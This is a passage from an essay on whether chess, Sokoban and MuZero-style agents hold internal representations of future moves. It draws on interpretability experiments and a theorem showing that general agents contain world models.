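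The link was not always responsible for the middle-layer solution. The researchers looked at forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, other links or heuristics were enough to keep it there.

Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quieter moves. To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues scored moves on properties such as king safety, using formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The researchers then calculated a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at layer 13. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648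 puzzles.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, and steering in random directions had much less effect. But it doesn't show that Leela already had a complete solution to each recovered puzzle. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so steering towards aggression can produce the right move even when Leela had no solution already. The steering also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, while adding 519 new successes.

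Leela's preference for quieter moves in these positions probably came from training on ordinary positions, where safe moves are usually sensible. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training on these positions themselves would have taught the same preference by running the search that generates the training targets. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's effort went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution.

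The forgotten puzzles matter for the definition of a stand-in, which has to guide behaviour as well as carry information. It makes more sense to say that a state guides behaviour if it reliably pushes the choice in the direction its information supports than to require that it always determine the outcome. Under the stricter requirement, the state for the rook's move would be a stand-in in solved puzzles but not in forgotten ones, although it has much the same effects inside the network in both. Similarly, someone who drives towards a closed bridge out of habit may still remember that it is closed. On this reading, the network still has stand-ins in the forgotten puzzles. But researchers can't infer from a wrong answer that a network lacked the relevant state, or from the presence of the state that the network will answer correctly.

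### Following the computation through the network

Patching a square shows that something there matters, but the square's activations mix many kinds of information. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated them into features. These are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". They studied BT4, a larger Leela network that also has 15 layers. For each attention and feed-forward stage, they trained a substitute that approximates the stage's output with only 30 of 16,384 features active per square. They then weakened features one at a time and recorded the effects on other features and on the chosen move.

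One of their examples is the puzzle with the knight on g6. A feature on g6 reflected that the pawn on h7 defends that square. A group of features for rook attacks was active on h4, where there was no rook. A feature in the last layer carried information from h4 to g6. This fits what Jenner and colleagues had found in the smaller network using other methods.

In another position, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. One of its features marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and it was correctly inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from a neighbouring square to h7, the probability of the queen's move fell to 9.3 per cent. Several features for queen attacks on h7 also weakened or switched off. The network behaved as if the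 rook defended the pawn when it did not, which is close to what philosophers mean by misrepresentation. However, the error concerned the present board and not a later move.

In the same position, BT4 also relied on a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the queen's move to 91.7 per cent, and deleting the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues traced this to features that indicated how well White's queen and king were protected. A procedure that tried the capture and examined the result would have found checkmate with or without the pawn.

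Such failures are rare. BT4 found the right move in 99.6 per cent of checkmate-in-one puzzles, and accuracy fell steadily to 70.7 per cent for checkmate in five. Limited look-ahead would produce that decline, but so would stored patterns, since longer combinations are more varied and each would have appeared less often in training. The tracing method's substitutes do not fully reproduce the original stages, especially attention in the middle layers, and the detailed accounts cover only a handful of positions.

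### Pattern matching or look-ahead

A reader of Jenner's post argued that the team's methods could not distinguish look-ahead from recognising patterns that span several moves. Using the same puzzle, the reader suggested that a network could first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4, so patching h4 would damage its answer even though it was not working through the moves. If no game in its training had included a bishop blocking the check in this way, it would play the knight move and lose a piece.

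Jenner replied that the two lie on a continuum. A network might learn the exception for one set of squares, for all checkmates on the h-file, for all rook checkmates, or for trapped queens as well as kings. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which serve many positions. The reader answered that looking ahead is different in kind, because it gives the right answer even for combinations nobody has seen. In the 2025 paper, Cruz also conceded that the experiments could not settle whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

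A test on unfamiliar positions would help. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran such tests on a different network, a 270-million-parameter model they had trained to imitate Stockfish's moves. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. The network still solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles containing such positions from start to finish, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary ones, so it had clearly learned more than a list of familiar boards.

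It did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2 per cent of its moves were legal but only 13.8 per cent were among Stockfish's ten best. Knights move the same way however many there are, so a fully general procedure should have done better. In the puzzles with extra queens, by contrast, the decisive pieces may often have stood in familiar arrangements. The results fit a network in the middle of Jenner's range. But nobody has shown that this network uses the mechanisms found in Leela, so the results are only indirect evidence about Leela.

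### How far Leela meets the conditions

Even if the pattern-matching objection is right about how Leela gets its information about later moves, Leela could still have a stand-in for them, because a learned pattern could produce one. Three of Yetman's four conditions are well supported. The probe shows that the activations carry information about the third move, and patching and cutting links show that the network uses the information stored on that move's square to choose the first move. The condition on robust behaviour has less support, because the evidence comes from a narrow set of puzzles and the best tests on unfamiliar boards used another network.

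It is less certain what the state on h4 represents. It might represent the rook's future move, or present facts, such as that h4 is unguarded and only a pawn stands between it and the king. These facts accompany the future move in the chosen puzzles, so a probe trained to find the third move would succeed either way. The experiment with the rook heads favours the first reading, since blocking h4's links for a rook did more damage than blocking its links for other pieces. A stronger test would replace the state for one third move with the state for another, and check whether Leela switches to the first move that prepares the new third move. Cruz's work on rival lines comes closest to this test, but its patches only weakened one line.

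The evidence that Leela meets Gładziejewski's conditions is mixed. The groups of heads for knights, bishops and rooks provide some structural resemblance, because their links match how those pieces move, and Leela's choices depend on them. Some of this structure came from the designers, who gave each square a list of the squares that any piece could reach from it in one move, but the network had to learn to sort these by type of piece. There is less evidence for anything like a picture of a future board. Jenner and colleagues first thought of looking for one, but it was unclear what form it would take or which of several possible futures it would show. They found information about particular moves instead.

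The state on h4 is also decouplable in the relevant sense, because it affects Leela's choice before there is a rook on h4. Watt's governor has no comparable state. The current position already determines the best continuation, so Facchin could argue that the information is available in the environment. But the weaker network received the same position and failed because the information was not in a form it could use. Leela needed several layers of computation before the later move could influence the earlier one. This fits Clark and Toribio's expectation about absent targets, though another network might still solve the same puzzles without a stand-in.

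Leela does not meet the condition on error detection, and in the forgotten puzzles its last layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. Planning also requires revising a line of moves after working out where it leads, and there is little evidence that Leela does this. Leela does not keep a plan between moves. Once Black's pawn has taken the knight, it receives the new position, discards all its earlier activations and has to find the rook's move again.

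## Planning box moves: agents that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping onto its square, which is possible only if the square beyond has no wall or other box. The player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner can't be moved again because the player can't get behind it, so the level is lost if the corner is not a target.

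Some mistakes in Sokoban only show many moves later. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a long corridor, with a box right beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agents in this section earn 1 point for each box they put on a target and 10 for finishing a level, so an agent that only reacts to the nearest opportunity gains 1 point from this push but can no longer earn the 10. Trying the push first doesn't help, because the agent can't undo it.

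### An agent without a model or a search procedure

Programs that play such games well have often combined a model that predicts the result of each action with a search procedure that uses the model to compare courses of action. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network without building in either. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and left the network to develop its own procedure for choosing actions.

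The network keeps in memory a grid of numbers that matches the Sokoban board. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines its numbers with those of the eight neighbouring squares, using the same weights for every square. A separate connection spreads a summary of the whole grid. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, in passes called ticks. Unlike Leela, it carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

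After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. An agent that Guez and colleagues trained with a built-in simulator of the game solved 84 per cent. A version with an ordinary memory instead of one laid out as a grid solved 74 per cent.

The researchers chose to judge planning by behaviour. In one test, they gave the agent extra time by making it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same and the network kept computing. The agent solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty after waiting, but the version with the ordinary memory did not improve. A lookup table would give the same answer however long it waited, so the result is evidence against memorised responses. It doesn't rule out a heuristic that needs several rounds of computation to combine information from distant parts of the board.

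### Reading routes from the grid

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent of the same design, which solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They guessed that the agent would store its plans square by square, so they trained probes for two properties of each square.

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, or "never".
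- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both properties depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let it finish each level before labeling the squares.

Their smallest probes read only the 32 numbers stored for the square in question. The researchers scored each probe with F1, which combines the share of its "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "lefts" it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 in all four directions. Probes given the same square of the visible board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That comparison is uneven, since a single square of the board shows almost nothing about where a box will go. When the probes read a three-by-three patch instead, scores from the board rose only to about 0.4, while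 scores from the network stayed above 0.9. Probes for the agent's own path did a little worse, scoring 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

A weighted sum of 32 numbers can't work out a route across a board, so the network must have done so already. Bush and colleagues also tried to read off each of the agent's next ten actions, using much larger probes on the whole grid, but these did only slightly better than probes on the board itself. The plan therefore seems to be stored more as directions attached to squares than as a numbered list of moves.

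### One level, tick by tick

The researchers decoded the arrows after every tick, which let them watch routes form. Chains of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met. When two chains led different boxes to the same target, one chain often switched to another target a few ticks later.

One of their handmade levels has the sealed-corridor trap, with a winding corridor of 14 squares. The agent starts directly below the near box, and the target at the corridor's mouth is directly above that box. Without intervention, the agent steps up, pushes the box onto the target and fails. When the researchers made it wait five steps, the arrows developed as follows.

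1. At first, an arrow runs up into the near box, which is the fatal push.
2. Meanwhile, a chain of arrows for the agent's own path grows backwards along the corridor from the box at the far end.
3. The chain reaches the target at the mouth, so the agent's planned path now runs across the square that the near box was about to fill.
4. The arrow into the near box changes. The agent will go round and push it to the right, out of the way.
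5. When the wait ends, the agent does this, enters the corridor and solves the level.

If information has to travel back along the corridor, the agent should need to wait longer when the corridor is longer, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no waiting steps for two-square corridors, two for ten-square corridors and three for fourteen-square ones. A heuristic that recognised blocked corridors immediately would not obviously need more time for longer ones.

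The revisions are imperfect. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes changed and sometimes still followed the longer route.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent used these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent had to walk to the boxes in one set of levels and push a box to a target in the other. Normally it took the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route to that route's first square. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each kind, with vectors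 from untrained probes for comparison.

| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The arrows decoded after an intervention also usually traced the long route, so the intervention seems to have worked by altering the plan. Alternatively, a "never" vector might act like an imaginary wall that the agent walks round. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment without the "never" vectors. Success fell in both sets, but much less for boxes than for the agent's own path, so the wall explanation is less plausible for boxes.

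The researchers also tested the agent on 200 corridor-trap levels, and it solved none without extra time. They then added a single arrow at the corridor's mouth, for the agent's later step into the corridor. With the right layer and strength, this often made the agent push the near box aside and solve the level, as if it had had time to trace the corridor. The added vector contained nothing about the near box, so changing the state for a later step had changed the first push. This is the test for decouplability suggested earlier with the ring of rooms.

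### Walking in circles

These agents sometimes walk in a small loop without touching a box, although every move carries a small penalty. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) collected 13,702 of these loops and argued that they give the network time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo.

Most loops began within the first five steps of a level, and they began when the decoded plan was poor. The plan's F1 score averaged 51 per cent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 per cent at matching times in other levels, and it then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with an equally long wait, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least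 60 per cent of levels. They also retrained the agent with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, and the agent used it in place of many of its loops. Some loops may still be accidents, but together these results are good evidence that training favoured delay.

The same researchers tested interventions on standard hard levels instead of handmade ones. Changing the box-direction state redirected the agent's next push 49 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent if success meant that at least one of the alternative directions worked. Most failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. Changing the agent-direction state worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent on the lenient count. Both figures are far below those for walking in the table above, probably because the levels tested there offered a second path and the researchers kept up the intervention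 along it.

### How the network extends, prunes and chooses

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids holding one number per square of the board. Of these 96 channels, 59 store routes. For instance, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can read these channels directly, without a probe.

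The routes grow through weights that link neighbouring squares. If "box right" is active on one square, these weights activate it on the next square to the right, which extends the route forwards. Other weights extend it backwards from a target. The weights that connect channels for different directions allow turns, but they are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

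Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing into them. These values also travel back along the route through the same weights. In one large level, a chain growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative values then spread back from the dead end and weakened that branch, while the other branch at the junction grew until it met the chain from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the second wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall. The plan then included an impossible push, which clearly shows that the network's internal state can be wrong.

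When channels for different directions compete for the same square, they suppress one another and the strongest wins. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and one route soon suppressed the other. When they deleted the weights between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. Length affects the choice only indirectly. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner.

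The network can also store a push for later. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the second direction in a separate long-term channel, where the first can't suppress it, and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has gone. To test whether the agent depends on such stored information, the researchers erased what the route channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

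It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Researchers in the 2024 study looked for a procedure that generates several complete or partial plans, scores each and picks the best. They did not find one, but had low confidence in that negative result. The later work found that partial routes compete, and that their strengths behave a little like scores. Either way, the network plans, because it revises its routes based on where they lead and then acts on them.

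A network can also spread the computation over several moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) used the agent-path probes on newer Sokoban networks and found that a two-layer network started with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. The two networks solved nearly the same share of levels.

### The agent's own moves or the world's response

A plan can represent what an agent will do without representing what will happen as a result. For example, someone who has memorised "left, left, right" may reach the station without knowing the streets. The two properties that Bush and colleagues probed seem to cover both actions and results, because one concerns the agent's steps and the other concerns the boxes.

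A plan for the boxes is hard to distinguish from a plan for the agent's own steps. An agent pushes a box left off a square by stepping left onto that square, so "a box will leave this square to the left" always implies "the agent will step left onto this square". The box moves that a probe decodes could therefore be a record of the agent's own most important steps. No probe for box pushes can exclude this, because the two descriptions are true at the same moments.

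Other evidence suggests that the network models the world. Bush and colleagues showed it boards with boxes and targets but no agent, so it had no steps to take. Its training had included no such boards, yet chains of arrows still linked boxes to targets, though in some cases they later disappeared. The weights that extend routes also reflect where a box ends up after a push in each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the situation.

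The network's knowledge of the rules is therefore in its weights, which stay the same from level to level, while its planned route is in its activations. Bush and colleagues suggest that the grid of activations can be seen as an "implicit" model of the environment. This is reasonable if it means that the network can work out some consequences of pushes. But the researchers decoded routes, not a series of future boards showing every box after each push. A route shows where a box will go if the agent follows its plan, but gives much less information about what would happen if the agent did something else.

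### Whether such a plan is a stand-in

Clark and Toribio asked for an inner state that stands in for something absent, not for a model of the rules that produced it, so a plan can qualify without an explicit model. Haugeland's three conditions, which they adopted, fit this network rather well. The agent coordinates its present move with pushes that may lie dozens of steps ahead, and the 2024 probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The route channels stand in for those pushes. The third condition, that the stand-ins belong to a general scheme, was the hardest to establish for macaques. The route channels meet it because the same few direction codes, placed on different squares, make up a route for any level.

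Brooks's strategy of using the world as its own model also works badly in Sokoban. A robot that bumps into something can turn round, but an agent that tests a push can make the level unsolvable. When the agent walks in circles, its activations change while the boxes stay where they are, which is the opposite of what Brooks recommended. Facchin could still point out that the whole board is in view, so the information needed to solve it is available outside the agent. In the corridor trap, though, the board is the same before and after the wait and only the network's internal state differs, yet the agent fails in one case and succeeds in the other.

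Sokoban may still be playable without stand-ins. The designers also made this kind of stand-in easy to learn by giving the network a memory shaped like the board, though the network still had to learn to fill that grid with directions that fit together. In preliminary tests, Bush and colleagues found similar directions in a network without memory, which built them up from layer to layer, but that network also processed the board as a grid.

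### Settling into a solution

A dynamicist could describe all this without mentioning plans. Activity spreads from boxes and targets, walls damp it, rival patterns suppress one another, and the grid settles into a stable state that determines the next move. Two equally good routes correspond to two stable states, like those in van Rooij and colleagues' account of judging a rod's reach, and a slight difference in strength decides which one the system settles into. Because a system pushed away from a stable state tends to return to it, this description even explains the awkward finding that the network usually returned to a better plan after Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor one on it and then stopped intervening.

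This account is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't rule out stand-ins. Changes on chosen squares sent a box or the agent along a chosen route, whereas they should only have disrupted play if the solution belonged only to the system as a whole. Direct changes to the box-movement channels produced the intended move 86 per cent of the time. The parts that settle correspond to particular pushes on particular squares, so the network has both attractor dynamics and a separate part for each step. This is close to what Schlosser's account of planning suggested.

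Researchers who know what the network's channels stand for can work out which of its thousands of activations to change to send a box right. Van Gelder would ask what the word "stand-in" adds, since the network's equations already determine everything it does. Those equations, unlike a brain's, are available in full, with all 1.29 million parameters, but they don't indicate which activations to change. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their knowledge of the channels to help the network with boards far larger than the ten-by-ten ones it had trained on, where long routes faded before their ends met. After they fitted an output stage that could handle any size and multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

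## Untried actions: MuZero and a theorem about general agents

A Sokoban agent's plan gives little information about what would happen if the agent departed from it, yet good choices often depend on such alternatives. Someone felling a tree may compare three possible cuts and make only one. The results of the other two never exist, so they can never produce a signal. Philosophers call these unrealised possibilities counterfactual.

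DeepMind's engineers built the game-playing program MuZero with a component for making predictions about untried actions, and let it learn what to predict.

### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searched through possible moves in chess, shogi and Go using the game rules its designers supplied. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced those rules with a network that learns from play. MuZero has three learned parts.

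- **Encoding:** a function h turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- **Transition:** a function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- **Prediction:** a function f takes a hidden state and, like Leela's two heads, returns move probabilities (the policy) and an estimate of the outcome (the value), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

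To choose a move in Go, MuZero combines them as follows.

1. It encodes the current board as s⁰.
2. It picks a move to imagine, and g computes the hidden state that would follow.
3. The function f estimates the value of that state and suggests replies.
4. The search adds the value to a running average for each imagined move that led there.
5. After 800 rounds of this, MuZero plays a move, favouring those the search tried most often.

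MuZero receives no new board between the first step and the last. At each hidden state s, the search tries the action a with the highest score on

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far after taking that action, p(a) is the probability the policy gives it, N(s) is the total number of tries from that state, N(s, a) is the number of tries of that action, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term directs the search towards actions that the policy favours but the search has not yet tried much.

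During training, MuZero encodes a position from a game it has played and passes the next five actions through g. The training algorithm compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the values with how the game went, and the policies with the preferences that searches produced at those positions. It adjusts all three functions together. This training doesn't require MuZero to reconstruct the board, so a hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or good moves.

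MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It outscored the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, it played as well as a search that used the true rules, even when both searched for about a hundred times as long as MuZero had in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped much less, and the policy played well without it.

The records of MuZero's training games include only the results of the moves it played. If it moved left, the record doesn't include what would have happened if it had moved right, so its predictions about moving right have to come from similar situations in which it did so.

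### How well the model handles unfamiliar actions

An agent with a good policy can score well even if its model is poor, so He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's model separately in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave each model sequences of actions, added up the rewards it predicted, and compared the totals with those from the real game.

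When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the model's errors were close to zero for short sequences. They grew steadily up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, although training had covered sequences of those lengths. The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 from each position, since the player can only push left or right) and every sequence of four in the other games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also badly misjudged the policies that the same agents adopted later.

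MuZero's predictions are thus most reliable for what it would probably do anyway. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues made the search treat all actions as equally promising and rely on the model's predicted rewards instead of f's value estimates. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, searching with the model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy seems to limit the search to actions whose results the model can predict. He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly gives MuZero richer estimates of values and good moves, and helps little in finding new ways to play.

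The test was harsh because the search went up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three games, while training covered only 10, 10 and 5. It shows that the model does not extend far, but a model could fail this test and still help compare a few plausible moves.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screen images. In 9-by-9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate after a few imagined moves and blurred after 20. In three Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially for small moving objects such as balls and ghosts. Training with the decoder encouraged the hidden states to preserve the board or screen image. The original MuZero was trained without one, so its hidden states may contain less of this information.

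One Gomoku search included moves that the rules forbid, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded boards for these moves were blurred. The search also continued after Black had won. White then completed five in a row too, but the estimated value did not change in White's favour. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the end. The model had learned that the result stands, which is what matters for choosing a move, although it had not learned that a finished game has no more moves.

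MuZero can also tolerate many errors because its search averages over a large number of imagined positions. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, and longer searches improved play. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches with thousands of simulations made play worse.

MuZero's hidden state for an imagined position is a good candidate for a stand-in. MuZero computes it before the position exists, uses it to judge a move, and can later detect that the prediction was wrong. It resembles the car in Gładziejewski's account that runs a miniature of itself through miniature tracks before setting off. But the hidden state has this role because engineers built a search procedure that requires it. MuZero therefore shows that learned stand-ins for untried actions can work, but not that an agent has to develop them.

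### Dreamer and the use of imagination in training

Hafner and colleagues have developed several versions of the Dreamer agent since 2020. These agents learn to reconstruct or predict their observations, so their hidden states must preserve details that may never affect a decision. According to *DreamTest* (2026), one part of the model infers the hidden state from the current observation, while another learns to predict it without that observation. Only the predicting part runs when Dreamer imagines a sequence of actions.

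Dreamer also differs from MuZero in using its model to train its policy on imagined sequences, rather than to search before every move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how one network, the actor, chooses actions in these sequences, and another, the critic, estimates the rewards still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to high imagined returns. Afterwards, the policy can act without an explicit search.

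Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. It practised inside its own model of Minecraft, so the model's predictions had to be good enough even for actions the agent had never taken in the real game. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey that covers Dreamer 4, warns that errors in such training compound along the paths the policy chooses. It also says that a fixed model fails most often in states the policy reaches only after it has changed, which is close to what He and colleagues found in MuZero.

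*World Models* (2026), another survey, says the resulting policy "implicitly encodes the outcome of many imagined trajectories". A policy could encode those outcomes without containing anything the agent consults as a model.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned a predictive model of its environment. Their paper, *General agents need world models*, also circulates as *General agents contain world models*. It argues against Brooks's proposal that agents can use the world as its own model instead of learning one. The theorem depends on four assumptions.

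- **Environment:** there are finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change.
- **Agent:** it observes the whole current state, receives a goal, and chooses actions without randomness.
- **Goals:** a goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
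- **Competence:** for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues showed that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.145 for goals of depth 21 and at most 0.014 for goals of depth 2,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information if it can pursue long enough goals. The world model in the theorem is the collection of all these estimates.

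### Ten presses of a lift button

The proof turns an agent's choices between goals into measurements. Suppose a robot works in a building with a faulty lift, which comes with a probability of 0.3 each time the robot presses the button. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the robot two ways to succeed. The robot can raise its left arm and press the button ten times, in which case it succeeds if the lift comes at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm and press ten times, in which case it succeeds if the lift comes more than k times.

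The robot can't influence how often the lift comes, so it does best by choosing the more likely outcome. The arm it raises reveals its choice. The researcher repeats the offer with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k arrivals | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right arm |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right arm |
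| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left arm |

With ten presses, a perfect robot switches arms at k = 3. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 presses, the robot switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. If the robot only has to succeed half as often as the best possible agent, it could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4 with ten presses, giving an estimate of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

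The researchers tried a simpler version of the algorithm on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them, but the algorithm still worked. However, these agents already had an explicit model and used it to choose their actions, so the experiment tests the extraction method but does not show that agents built without a model come to contain one.

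### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The theorem does not extend to myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. Any such list would also be perfect in a world where all actions have the same effects, and where a given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

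An agent's choices on a single task can still carry some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) found that learning which policy is best for a given task provides bits equal to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to determine the hundreds of probabilities involved.

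This boundary differs from the one Clark and Toribio drew. The result of an agent's next action lies in the future, so it is an absent target by their definition, but a myopic agent can handle it without a recoverable model. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole current state, and it does not treat abstract targets separately. Among absent targets, it covers the consequences of actions but not, for example, a macaque's memory of who groomed whom.

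The theorem also depends on the agent having many goals. Leela and the Sokoban agents look many moves ahead, but each has only one overall goal, so the theorem does not apply to them. An agent with one goal can learn which action is best in each state and ignore everything else. An agent whose goals keep changing needs information that is useful for any goal, such as the probabilities of what follows each action. Clark and Toribio's argument did not include this reason for having a model.

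### Acting at random and succeeding unawares

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below a half, and to agents that don't see the whole current state. The estimates are less exact when the agent chooses at random. In one example, with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and a δ of 0.2, the method could return 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The researcher then needs far fewer kinds of goal, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

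In the extension to unseen states, a researcher can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices even if every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy in the proof makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually reach the right state and try the right action often enough. As Cifuentes points out, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The result no longer holds if the goals concern what the agent observes, and it might fail if the agent had to succeed quickly.

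A robot like this would have no stand-in for its current position or for the lift's last arrival. Something in its structure must reflect the lift's reliability, or it would raise the wrong arm. But that part of its structure could be fixed, like the sonar network's connection weights, which stay the same for every echo.

### A model in the choices and a model the agent consults

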